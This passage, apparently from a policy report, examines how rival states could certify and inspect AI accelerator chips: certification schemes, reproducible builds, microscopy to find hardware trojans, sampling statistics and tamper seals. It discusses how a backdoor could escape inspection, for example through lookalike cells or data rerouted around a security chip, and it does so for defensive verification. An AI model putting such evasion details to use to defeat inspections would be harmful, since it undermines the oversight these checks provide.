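ROCA does not affect ECDSA or SM2, because neither needs secret primes. But in 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that another Infineon library leaked ECDSA private keys through electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. An attacker needs physical access to the device and costly equipment, but these requirements would not stop a state that owns the chips.

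To reduce the risk of similar failures, a governance scheme should make the logs of device certificates public, so that anyone can search the keys for patterns, as the Masaryk team did. It should also require makers to publish the code that generates keys and signatures. A certificate would still mean only that particular people failed to break a chip in the time they had, so the states need a way to suspend it quickly if someone else later breaks the chip.

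### Four ways for rivals to share the work

Under full mutual recognition, State A would accept State B's certificate without repeating the certification work, so design secrets would stay in the maker's country. But State A would have to trust State B's certifying body, and the rivals are still trying to build that trust. The body could approve a chip with a deliberate weakness, and State A would have no evidence to challenge the approval.

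With **two national certificates against one protection profile**, each chip would need a certificate from both states, so neither state would have to trust the other to report the result honestly. The shared criteria make this practical today. However, the maker would have to show its design to the rival state's laboratory. Either state could also fail a chip for commercial or political reasons, so the profile needs to require written findings that the maker can answer.

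**Paired laboratories**, one chosen by each state, would test the same samples side by side. If one team extracts a key, the other can watch it repeat the attack and check the claim for itself. This arrangement still exposes the makers' secrets to a rival, although the laboratories could work at the maker's site and leave the documents there. A laboratory might also find a flaw, keep it for its country's intelligence service and pass the chip. No rule can prevent this, but hiding a flaw is riskier when a second competent team may find it and report it.

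Using a **third-country laboratory** would expose the design to fewer people in either rival state. Singapore or Malaysia could host one, for example, since both are authorizing members of the CCRA. But the larger power that the host country depends on might pressure it, and few laboratories can attack an advanced chip as capably as a state could. Many of the best are in countries allied with the United States.

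| Option | Who sees secret design data | What happens in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full mutual recognition | The maker's own state | State A must accept the certificate or leave the arrangement |
| Two national certificates | Both states | The chip fails until both are satisfied |
| Paired laboratories | Both states' chosen teams | The teams repeat the test on a reserve sample |
| Third-country laboratory | The host country | The laboratory's finding decides, if both agreed to that in advance |

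Secret design data is less of an obstacle if the evaluation concentrates on an open root of trust and open reporting firmware. Export controls are still an obstacle, because the American exemption for standards work does not cover sending an advanced accelerator to a laboratory in China. Nvidia could make the root of trust on a small test chip with no AI processor, which might fall outside the controls. But testing that chip would not show how Nvidia had connected the root of trust inside the accelerator, and those connections could contain a hidden path to the key. Both sides would still have to test the complete accelerator somewhere, perhaps under a licence for that purpose.

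The best arrangement is probably a combination. Each government would decide whether to issue its own certificate, paired laboratories would carry out the test attacks, and a third country could keep reserve samples and supervise repeat tests.

### A certification path for one accelerator

Suppose a Chinese company designs an accelerator called A1, with an open root of trust and one key for each cryptographic suite. DMTF finishes the governance profile in December 2027, early enough for A1's design to include the new hardware. The dates and sample sizes here are illustrative.

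By December 2027, the two states agree on a protection profile, written alongside the governance profile, that covers the root of trust, the firmware that builds reports and the tamper-evident package. It uses EAL4 as a base but raises the assumed attack potential to "high".

**During 2028** the company writes its security target. Evaluators from both states examine the permanent start-up code before manufacturing begins.

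The first chips arrive in June 2029. Each state runs its own conformance suite over a network while the chips stay at the factory. A failure at this stage usually requires a firmware correction, and the tests take hours to repeat.

**From July 2029 to June 2030** the paired laboratories attack 60 chips from a batch of 1,000 and leave another 30 sealed in a third country. To choose the 90, State A picks a secret random number a and State B a secret random number c. They exchange hashes of the two numbers, then reveal the numbers and calculate

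sᵢ = SHA-256(a ‖ c ‖ i) mod 1,000

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until they have 90 positions in the batch. Neither state could have steered the choice, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Outside the calculation, they must fix the order of the batch in advance.

Each laboratory sends the other a hash computed from its report and a random value, and they reveal the reports only after both hashes have arrived. This prevents a laboratory that has done no work from copying the other's conclusions.

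Suppose the American team recovers an SM2 key from the chip's power consumption and the Chinese team does not. The American team then repeats the attack on three reserve chips with both teams present. If the attack works again, the company changes the signing code and the laboratories retest it. If the attack fails, State A can still refuse its certificate but must publish its reasons.

In July 2030 each state issues its certificate, which names the chip revision, the approved firmware, and the hash of the permanent code under both SHA-384 and SM3. American and Chinese bodies also validate the cryptographic modules, each for its own country's algorithms. The evaluation ends about a year after the first chips arrive, so the company may want to sell A1 before then. The states could accept early chips provisionally if the company agrees to replace them should the laboratories find a flaw in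 the silicon.

After certification, the states must compare the chips on sale with the ones that passed. If the maker has altered 1% of a large shipment, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

After a firmware update, the conformance suites can run again the same day, and evaluators can review only the changed components during the provisional period. A change to the root of trust in silicon would require a whole new evaluation. Common Criteria moves certificates to an archive after five years. A similar limit would make the states reassess A1 in July 2035, when attacks will have improved and many of the accelerators may still be running.

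## Checking a rival's chips without relying on its certificates

If State A still doubts that the accelerators in State B's data centres match the samples the laboratories approved, it would want to gather its own evidence. Its inspectors can read the firmware's source code, photograph the circuits of sample chips, take measurements from working chips, and insist on choosing which chips they examine.

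### Source review and reproducible builds

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010 to do this kind of review on the telecoms equipment that Huawei sells to British network operators. Huawei owns the centre, but its staff need British security clearance. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, checks its technical work. A board of officials, operators and a Huawei executive has published the findings, for example in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

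Reading source code is not enough, because equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable version that build tools produce from the source. A maker could show inspectors harmless source code and ship a binary built from something else. Inspectors can rule this out by building the binary themselves and comparing it with the one in the equipment. The comparison is simple only if the same source always produces the same binary, which engineers call a reproducible build. Ordinary build tools often prevent this by inserting the date or handling files in a different order each time.

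HCSEC needed eight years to get from its first attempt to eight matches:

| Year | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because Huawei had sent only part of the code |
| 2016 | Huawei promised to supply the full code and build environments |
| 2018 | One product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could use that version; checks on three others were unfinished |
| 2019 | HCSEC confirmed matches for eight product builds |
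| 2020 | Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the requirement |

The figure for 2020 comes from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The government has apparently not published a report since, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

Huawei's build process caused much of the delay. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that some tools gave varying results and that HCSEC could not easily recreate many of the build environments. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Even after the eight matches in 2019, it described the work as "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process still did not produce matching builds. A maker that plans for reproducible builds from the start should do better, especially with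 firmware as small as the code that measures a chip and reports on it.

HCSEC's reviewers accepted a binary that was equivalent to Huawei's but not necessarily identical, as long as someone could explain the differences. A governance specification should require identical binaries, because an attestation contains only a hash and even a one-bit difference would make the comparison fail. It should also require the maker to publish the exact build tools. The maker's signature should be stored outside the measured code, because inspectors don't have the key to reproduce it. State A could then calculate its own reference values instead of accepting the maker's.

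A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that the code can still be insecure, and HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. Each additional version also adds work for inspectors. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC, which had 39 staff at the end of that year, had to analyse each one. An accelerator maker should supply the same reporting firmware to every customer, so that inspectors have one version to review for each model.

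Reviewing source code cannot show what the hardware does. A rigged root of trust could report the hash of the approved code while the chip runs something else. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) faced a milder form of this problem when Huawei began replacing American components after US sanctions. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected the centre to need more effort and skill in hardware analysis to provide the same confidence.

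### Comparing the silicon with its design

A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. The layout file that the designer sends to the factory records the type and position of every cell. If someone changes a few cells before the chip is made, the chip may have a back door that nobody can find by reading its firmware.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors with an electron microscope could find such changes. They used four chips that Moos had designed, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes (smaller numbers are newer generations). Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the layout files. A "red team" made ten changes per chip, and a "blue team" looked for them without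 knowing where they were. The blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells, and used software to compare the photographs with the altered layout.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
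| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. That rate is low, but a person has to check each alarm. Dust or debris caused some of them, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum suggests that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

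All three misses were on the newest chip, where the images may have been too poor or the cells too similar. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. But they also found that some cells with different functions look alike. Their method could not separate five such pairs in the 28 nm cell library, one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library. An attacker who knew this could choose a change that the inspection would miss in every chip. Dorschel and colleagues showed with a simulated design that such a change could undermine a small processor's security.

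Designers can prevent this problem by leaving lookalike cells out of the chip, which would make it only slightly larger or slower. A governance specification should require this for the root of trust. Other changes would still be hard to see. The blue team photographed only the layer that contains the cells, so its test did not cover the wiring above them. A dishonest factory could also change how transistors behave without visibly changing their shape.

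An accelerator is much larger than these test chips. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm², while the area examined on the 28 nm chip was 0.962 mm². At the same rates, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's features are also much smaller than those of the 28 nm chip, so faster microscopes would have to make up for the finer detail as well as the larger area.

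The inspectors also need a layout file they can trust. If State B supplies a file that already contains a back door, the chip will match it. State A would have to review the human-readable description of the circuit and confirm that the layout does the same thing. According to Baker and colleagues, matching a scanned layout to such a description is an unsolved research problem. Without any file, inspectors could still compare chips with each other, but they would find only chips that differ from the rest and would miss a back door present in every chip.

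### Measuring chips without destroying them

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so it can't be used to check the chips State B will use. X-rays could in principle show every layer, including the wiring, without damaging the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes an assessment that such methods are promising but at an early stage.

*BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a large research machine in Hamburg. The researchers first had to expose and thin the chip, so the experiment did not show that a chip can be inspected this way and then put back into service.

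Laboratory equipment is easier to get but slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using the previous detector. The researchers thought under two hours might have been enough. If the layers of interest are 10 micrometres thick, the imaged volume covers 120 square micrometres of the chip, so even at two hours per patch, one square millimetre would take almost two years. Infrared light is another option, but Dorschel and colleagues note that it shows less detail.

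Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use or radio emissions and compare them with those of an untampered chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that this typically finds a hidden circuit only if it makes up at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the whole design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a hidden circuit of several million, more than enough for a back door, could escape notice. In a security chip with 10 million transistors, the limit would be 1,000 to 10,000 transistors. Methods developed since 2015 may do better.

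Inspectors need a chip they know is sound to compare others against. They could measure a sample, then destroy it and check its cells against the layout. If the sample passes, its recorded measurements become the reference for chips that remain in use. A chip's built-in self-test cannot replace this process, because whoever alters the chip can alter the test circuit too.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start simpler checks, such as counting chips and installing cameras in data centres, if states gave them access. Cameras can show that nobody has removed an accelerator, but not what is inside it.

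### Letting the inspectors choose

If inspectors can examine only some of the chips, they should choose which ones themselves. Cryptographers call one version of this "cut and choose". The maker delivers more chips than the data centre needs, the inspectors pick some at random for destructive examination in a laboratory, and the operator installs the rest. A maker who has altered a few chips cannot know in advance whether they will be examined or installed.

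Let p be the share of chips that State B has altered, and d the chance that an examination reveals the alteration in such a chip. Each randomly chosen chip exposes the cheating with probability p × d, so the chance that n chips all fail to expose it is (1 − p × d)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of catching one altered chip, the inspectors need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p × d)

The table rounds n up to a whole chip and assumes that each accelerator costs $30,000:

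| Altered chips | Detection in an altered chip | Samples needed | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $9.0 million |
| 1% | 90% | 332 | $10.0 million |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | $17.9 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | $89.9 million |

The 50% row matches the blue team's result on the 28 nm chip, where it found three of the six replaced cells. Imperfect detection raises the cost, but looking for rarer cheating raises it much more.

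The sample size barely depends on how many chips State B owns, once the number is large. A sample of 299 is about 0.03% of a million accelerators. In a batch of 1,000 with ten altered chips, the inspectors would need to sample 258, over a quarter of the batch. Sampling by destruction therefore suits inspecting a whole national fleet better than inspecting a single small data centre.

States should set the target for p according to how many altered chips would matter. If a forbidden training run needs 10,000 accelerators and State B owns a million, inspectors need to be able to detect when 1% of the chips have been altered. Looking for 0.1% would mean testing about ten times as many chips to catch a group of 1,000 accelerators, which might be too small to break the agreement.

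The formula assumes that the inspectors' misses are independent. A larger sample helps if, for example, dust hides an alteration on one chip but not on the next. But if State B uses lookalike cells that the inspectors can never distinguish, d is zero and no sample is large enough.

The number of chips inspectors must examine also depends on how the factory makes the alteration. Factories print circuits through photomasks, and a single exposure covers at most 858 mm². An H100-sized chip nearly fills that area, so a mask has room for only one chip's pattern, and altering it would alter every chip printed with it. To alter only 1% of its accelerators, State B would need a second set of masks, which would cost millions of dollars for an advanced process. Thoroughly examining one chip from each set could then be enough, but only if the inspectors knew about every set.

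Small chips need a different sampling method because about 200 chips of 4 mm² fit into one exposure, and a cheater could alter just one of those positions without buying extra masks. This would affect 0.5% of the chips, so inspectors sampling at random would need 598 chips for a 95% chance of catching an altered one. If they took one chip from every position in the exposure on an uncut wafer, they would need about 200 and would be certain to include an altered chip if that wafer's masks had been altered. Inspectors should therefore pick some whole wafers at random before the factory cuts them.

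HCSEC's experience shows how an inspected company can weaken inspectors' control over what they examine without openly refusing it. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC must be free to decide which products HCSEC analyses, after a contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice. Auditors also found that in 2020 Huawei delivered hardware late for six of nine requests. The board was satisfied that the delays had done no harm, but a rival state could use a similar delay to prepare clean replacement chips. Inspectors of accelerators should choose the chips on site, then seal them and take them away the same day.

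### What the inspectors would learn

A thorough inspection would give State A much of what State B most wants to hide. To check a whole accelerator against its layout, State A would need the layout file, which would help a competitor copy the chip. The cell library in that file would also reveal details of the factory's manufacturing process. Even for Moos's academic chips, Puschner and colleagues published only a reduced version of the design files.

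Inspectors also learn about weaknesses in the equipment they check. HCSEC normally reports a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw is nationally significant, HCSEC may delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protects its networks, and the HCSEC Oversight Board says this happened in 2019. Britain had a strong reason to get these flaws fixed because the equipment was in its own networks, but State A would have no such reason to get flaws in State B's accelerators fixed.

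Inspectors, like the paired laboratories, could work at the maker's site. They should use computers with no network connection and leave with only a finding and the hashes that support it. These rules would stop inspectors from taking a layout file, but not from remembering a flaw and reporting it when they return home.

Sanctions can also obstruct an inspection. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, the restrictions covered HCSEC because it was part of Huawei's British company. This delayed some of HCSEC's tools and equipment. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move HCSEC into a separate company in November 2020. An agreement on accelerators should exempt the inspectors' equipment from such restrictions in advance.

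### A separate security chip

One reply to the secrecy problem is that only a small, separate security chip needs to be open. It would hold the keys and sign the reports, as the guarantee processor does in the FlexHEG design, and the accelerator's layout could stay secret. This would make inspection far cheaper. The factory could make the security chip with an older process, such as 40 nm, where the blue team found every change. Dorschel and colleagues also found fewer very similar cells in the 40 nm library than in the other three.

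If each security chip cost $10, destroying 299 of them would cost about $3,000, compared with $9 million for 299 accelerators. If each took 53 hours to photograph, as the 40 nm test chip did, ten microscopes could photograph all 299 security chips in about 66 days. A root of trust inside the accelerator, such as Caliptra, would have an equally open design, but its features would be as small as the rest of the accelerator's and much harder to photograph.

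The security chip's signature is worth little unless something ties it to the accelerator's real behaviour. The designers have several options:

- **Reports from the accelerator.** The accelerator tells the security chip what it is running. This is easy to build, but an altered accelerator can lie, and the security chip would sign the lie.
- **Control of start-up.** The security chip measures the accelerator's firmware and then releases it. An altered accelerator might still ignore that firmware and run a hidden copy of its own.
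- **Control of data.** As in FlexHEG, the accelerator's data passes through the security chip. The accelerator can then do little useful work in secret, because it cannot exchange the results with other chips.

The security chip would be tied most strongly to the accelerator if it controlled the accelerator's data, but an old, small chip would be too slow. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink, far more than a simple 40 nm chip could handle. Designers could let the security chip hold the keys and apply the rules while a faster component moves the data. Inspectors would then need to trust that component too, although it could be much simpler than an accelerator.

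Measurements from outside the accelerator provide a partial check on all three designs. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a data centre's declared work with readings from power meters and other sensors. If 1,024 accelerators draw 700 watts each for a 30-day month, they use about 516 megawatt-hours. An operator hiding 10% of that time would have to account for about 52 megawatt-hours. A meter can easily measure that amount, but power use varies with the type of work, and estimating what a declared job should have used is an open research problem.

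Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared job on a cluster that both states trust and compare the results, an approach Scher and Thiergart discuss. This would test the operator's claim without relying on the accelerator's signature. It could not show what else the accelerator had done, and a cluster that both states trust would be difficult to build.

The separate security chip therefore seems worth having, because both sides could examine one important part thoroughly. Inspectors would still need to be able to check the accelerator and its connection to the security chip, because an owner could reroute the accelerator's data around that chip.

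### Seals and site visits

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated hardware attestation. A valid signature from a machine in State B's possession is therefore strong evidence only if nobody has tampered with the machine. The signature cannot establish that, so inspectors have to examine the machine in person.

Inspectors could check for tampering between those visits by covering the joints of an enclosure with a coating containing randomly scattered particles, photographing the pattern, and comparing it with the photograph at the next visit. Anyone who opened the enclosure would have to reproduce the pattern to avoid detection. The enclosure should surround everything the report relies on, including the link between the security chip and the accelerator. If the report also depends on the host processor, the seal may have to cover the whole server.

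Inspectors can check seals quickly enough to look for rare cheating. At five minutes per seal, one inspector can check 2,995 in about 250 hours without destroying any accelerators. If 0.1% of accelerators are in violation, this gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that the inspector recognises every broken seal. An inspector who notices only half of the broken seals would need to check about 5,990. State B would have time and spare equipment to practise opening seals, so both sides should try to defeat the design before they rely on it.

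The timing of inspections also matters. Suppose an owner needs ten days to open a server, alter it and hide the traces. If inspectors come exactly every 90 days, the owner can do the work just after they leave. If they come unannounced and at random, once every 90 days on average, and check every server, they have about an 11% chance of arriving during any ten-day period. An owner who altered ten servers, one after another, would face about a 67% chance of an inspection while one was open.

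Random selection can also protect State B, which may fear that the inspectors' seals and cameras contain hidden transmitters. State A could bring twice as many devices as it needs and let State B choose half to take apart, provided the inspectors install the other half immediately.

Remote reports would cover the weeks between physical inspections. How long State A can rely on them depends on how quickly State B could break into a machine and restore its seals. The specification should therefore let the verifier set a maximum time since the last inspection and reject reports from any accelerator that has exceeded it.
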